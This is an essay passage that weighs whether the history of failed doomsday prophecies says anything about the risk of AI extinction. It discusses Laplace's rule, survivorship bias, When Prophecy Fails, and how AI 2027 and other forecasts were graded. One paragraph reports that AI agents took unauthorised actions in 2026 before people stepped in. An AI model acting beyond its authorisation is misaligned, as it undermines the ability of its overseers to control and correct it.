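> probability = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop you from concluding that something can never happen because it hasn't happened yet. Suppose a critic collects 200 predictions that a godlike being would soon arrive, none of which came true. The rule gives 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5 per cent. Suppose someone worried about AI instead collects 30 warnings about new weapons, diseases and invaders, three of which came true. The rule gives 4 ÷ 32, or 12.5 per cent. The second answer is about 25 times the first, although neither calculation uses any evidence about AI itself.

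People could also disagree about how many failures to count. The Jehovah's Witnesses' five dates could be five failures or one failure repeated. If later prophets mostly copied earlier ones, and the 200 predictions come from only 20 independent sources, the critic's answer rises to 1 ÷ 22, or about 4.5 per cent.

Rationalists debated this question on LessWrong in 2009. A user called taw put cryonics in the class of promises of eternal life, the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, and superhuman AI in the class of beliefs in almost omnipotent beings. By taw's count, no belief in any of these classes had ever come true. Yudkowsky replied that taw's scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said also had a success rate of zero. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

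Predictions of a new world and predictions that things will stay much the same both have success rates above zero. As other users pointed out, farming and the Industrial Revolution each produced something that can fairly be called a new world. And most of next year will be much like this year.

Yudkowsky proposed trusting predictions based on past cases when there are a dozen that differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another. Christmas shopping qualifies, because people predict how long it will take better by remembering last year than by imagining the details. But the test is too permissive. William Miller, an American preacher, worked out from the book of Daniel that Christ would return in the 1840s, while the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famine in the 1970s from figures on population and food. Those two forecasts differ from each other at least as much as either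 differs from a forecast about AI, so a class containing both would pass the test, even though it would be too mixed for its average to be of much use.

One suggestion in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, another LessWrong thread, is to use only the cases that belong to all the proposed classes. For AI, these might be warnings of human extinction from experts about a technology they were building. There are very few such cases, and if you keep adding conditions, only AI is left. With no past cases, Laplace's rule gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50 per cent. That figure reflects only our ignorance and is no reason for alarm.

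A reference class can at best supply a starting point. Suppose you then learn something about AI that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, someone who started at 0.5 per cent should move to about 9 per cent, and someone who started at 12.5 per cent should move to about 74 per cent. The starting point and the strength of the evidence both matter a great deal, and we can't judge the strength of the evidence about AI from the history of prophecy.

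### Coffee, tobacco and the population bomb

People often make the track-record argument with a single example. Alexander wrote an essay about this in 2024, after reading a thread whose point was that AI would be safe because coffee, which people once feared, turned out to be safe. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

Alexander then noticed that his own side argues in a similar way. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which was already well known. To make a stronger case, Russell would have to show that such mistakes are common, and the critics would have to show that false alarms outnumber the dangers that people ignored,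 such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander doubts that anyone has done either. Even the coffee example is weak, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them.

Palladium makes a much better case than the coffee thread, because it follows a series of predictions of technological apocalypse in one civilisation. The first to become popular with the public came after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through air power. Fears of nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming followed.

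In the magazine's account, each fear develops in a similar way. Intellectuals show that some disaster is possible in principle. Then some of them argue more loosely that it is coming within a decade or two, and activists and novelists drop the caveats. When the disaster hasn't arrived after 20 or 30 years, the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. The idea of dangerous machines was already old, so on this account Yudkowsky's contribution was to make the claim that they were coming soon intellectually respectable.

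The gap between "possible" and "soon" is a real weakness in many forecasts about AI, and a critic can point it out without mentioning religion. But the record of failure is less uniform than it looks:

| Warning | What happened | A fair mark |
|---|---|---|
| The next war will wipe out European civilisation | The war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, and Europe recovered | Right about a disaster, wrong about its size |
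| Nuclear war will end civilisation | Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 | Untested |
| Overpopulation will bring mass starvation in the 1970s | Food production outpaced population | Wrong |
| Pollution will make the earth uninhabitable | Rich countries forced industry to clean up | Partly prevented |
| Global warming will do great harm | The planet is still warming | Open |

A warning that people act on can end up looking like a false alarm. Palladium mentions that manufacturers have replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They did so because scientists had warned about the damage and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster, so this defense should count only if the warning changed what people did. It doesn't help Ehrlich much, because when he published *The Population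 Bomb* in 1968, plant breeders were already spreading the new wheat that prevented the famines it predicted.

Palladium also grants that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and that we must be closer to a technological apocalypse now than in 1918. This weakens any argument from past failed predictions, because having survived less destructive technology is little assurance that we will survive more destructive technology.

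### Why survivors have a perfect record

If a prediction of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that all such predictions have failed.

If each of 100 planets had a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself in any century, about 12 would be left after three centuries. Historians on those 12 could truthfully write that every prediction of the end of the world had failed, but so could historians on 100 very safe planets. The failed predictions therefore give no evidence about a planet's safety beyond the fact that it has survived.

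Survival is still some evidence of safety. About 112 planets remain and 100 of them are safe, so someone who knows only that they live on one of them could put the chance that it is safe at about 89 per cent. (Philosophers dispute whether people may treat themselves as a random draw in this way.) But survival is evidence only about dangers that the planet has already been through. Humanity has lived with volcanoes for its whole history and with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. It has never lived with a machine that is better than people at everything, so its survival so far is almost no evidence about whether it would survive one.

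Religious prophets can't use the same excuse, because plenty of people would have been there to see Christ return in 1844. The effect also doesn't make any particular forecaster more believable. A hypochondriac who has expected to die every year for 40 years will eventually be right, but his predictions don't help anyone work out when he will die.

Since nobody can observe human extinction, people have to learn from smaller disasters and near misses. Many warnings about mass death have come true, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Such cases show one way a nuclear war could start, but not how likely it is.

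AI now has cases of this kind. In 2026, several laboratories reported that their own agents had taken unauthorised actions. Present safeguards are therefore imperfect, but none of these agents came close to killing everybody, and people were able to find out what they had done and step in. We can't tell from these reports whether people could still do that with a far more capable system, and the extinction argument depends on the answer.

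### Climate scientists and AI researchers

In an essay for other effective altruists, a student of philosophy and religion tries to separate believable warnings from unbelievable ones by comparing evangelicals who expect the end times, climate scientists, and people who fear AI. The student concludes that people who fear AI resemble the evangelicals more than the scientists, and that effective altruists should therefore prioritize climate change over AI. The student objects in particular to Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is 10 per cent from AI and about 0.1 per cent from climate change.

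The argument depends on track records, not just resemblance. Climate scientists have made predictions that others could check. In a review of 17 older climate models, all 17 correctly projected warming, and ten got the rate about right. AI researchers, by contrast, repeatedly promised too much. In 1973, a report to the British government described widespread disappointment with the previous 25 years of AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in the early 1980s and cost $850 million, had achieved little when it ended in 1992.

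This was a reasonable argument against anyone who said that human-level AI was just around the corner, but the evidence has since shifted against it. Ord relied on a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. When AI Impacts asked researchers again in 2023, that date had moved up to 2047. Measured results point in the same direction, which makes the change harder to dismiss as hype. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, said that recent benchmark performance suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. People who distrusted AI researchers in 1992 for being too optimistic about their machines now have reason to consider that many forecasters have been too cautious.

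The comparison with climate science is also uneven, because the climate models that did well predicted temperatures, not human extinction. The equivalent test for AI researchers is whether they can predict what their machines will be able to do. Neither group has a track record of predicting human extinction because, as the example of the survivors' planets illustrates, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

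The student adds that climate change is a gradual process with known causes, whereas the apocalypse and the AI catastrophe are sudden breaks with history. It is fair to ask for more evidence before believing in a sudden break. But some forecasters expect AI to change the world gradually, through the economy, and people could lose control that way too. The student doesn't dismiss the danger, and ends by discussing less dramatic ways AI could do harm.

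### What the saucer believers did next

Critics sometimes compare AI forecasters to prophets, who believe more strongly after a prediction fails. The usual evidence that prophets do this is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue the faithful. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, her followers, who had made little effort to win converts before, then began to seek them eagerly.

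In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checked this story against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that almost none of it holds up. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months. They had sent letters to editors, planned a book, and pressed teenage visitors to accept that they were among the elect. When the flood did not come, the group broke up within weeks. Martin soon told the editor of a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected spacemen to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings never defend the prophecy.

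The researchers also helped produce the events they reported. One observer faked messages from space, and Martin took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone.

Later studies of other groups mostly did not find the effect. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s saw no burst of recruiting after its prophecy failed, and two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced recruiting. Kelly's companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), disputes the common scholarly view that such groups usually survive. He thinks that view suffers from survivorship bias, because groups that have collapsed are hard to study. This bias may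 have misled scholars of failed prophecy in much the same way as it misled the historians on the surviving planets.

Kelly's finding is limited because he counts only the belief in the flood as disconfirmed, and Martin and her closest followers went on believing in messages from space. A critic of AI forecasts could say that this is the pattern to worry about, in which people quietly drop the date and keep their other beliefs. One commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the paper, observes that Festinger responded to his own theory's failed test by promoting the theory to the world, as the theory predicts.

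Some groups do survive by recalculating. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, traces how the Jehovah's Witnesses' calculations of the last days changed over four periods. He argues that the organisation doesn't share Festinger's idea of a prophecy as a prediction that can fail. For example, the Witnesses still teach that 1914 was the right year. They say Christ began to rule invisibly in heaven then, which nobody on earth could have checked.

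### AI forecasters mark their own work

If AI forecasters behaved like the Witnesses, we would expect them to explain away their misses. The best case to examine is *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander co-wrote, because it made dated predictions and its first year is over. In February 2026, two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published the results for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

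*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* mentions that averaging over individual predictions, rather than over categories of prediction, gives higher figures, with a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse indicator and led with the lower number. If the slower pace continues, the transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take even longer because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

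In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project also admitted that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research and programming in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

A hostile reader will still see a date that has moved. AI 2027 has had a note at the top since critics took its title as a prediction. According to the note, 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. They had written much the same in a footnote on the day of publication, so they didn't invent this explanation afterwards. But they chose to put the year in the title, so they can hardly blame readers for remembering it.

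Kokotajlo also made predictions in 2021, when he described what he thought AI would be like in each year up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, says he got it all right, then lists three exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected an AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but one did in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda, which did not appear. The praise comes from a friendly source, but two of the three misses were events that happened sooner than he expected.

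Other forecasters have done worse. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews what people predicted for that year. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, which the review marks as mostly false. Someone else had given a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward. A programmer had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would build an AI that could prove theorems as well as he could. Neither happened, though the programmer, unlike most prophets, was willing to stake money on his prediction.

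Outsiders now check these forecasts as well. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would match humans generally by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that freely available models would fall behind), two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey that asked people to register their forecasts for the year, so that nobody could adjust them later.

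Unlike the Witnesses with 1914, these forecasters accept that their predictions can fail, and they publish figures on the failures. They could still protect their forecast from failure in a subtler way, by scoring their benchmark predictions honestly each year while postponing the predicted catastrophe a little each time. They would be easier to trust if they also said what would make them abandon the forecast of catastrophe, not just change its date.

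Accurate early predictions wouldn't settle the matter either. *AI 2027* could be right about every benchmark and every company's revenue until 2030 and still be wrong about the ending in which an AI kills nearly everyone, because that ending depends on what the AI is trying to do and whether anyone can stop it.
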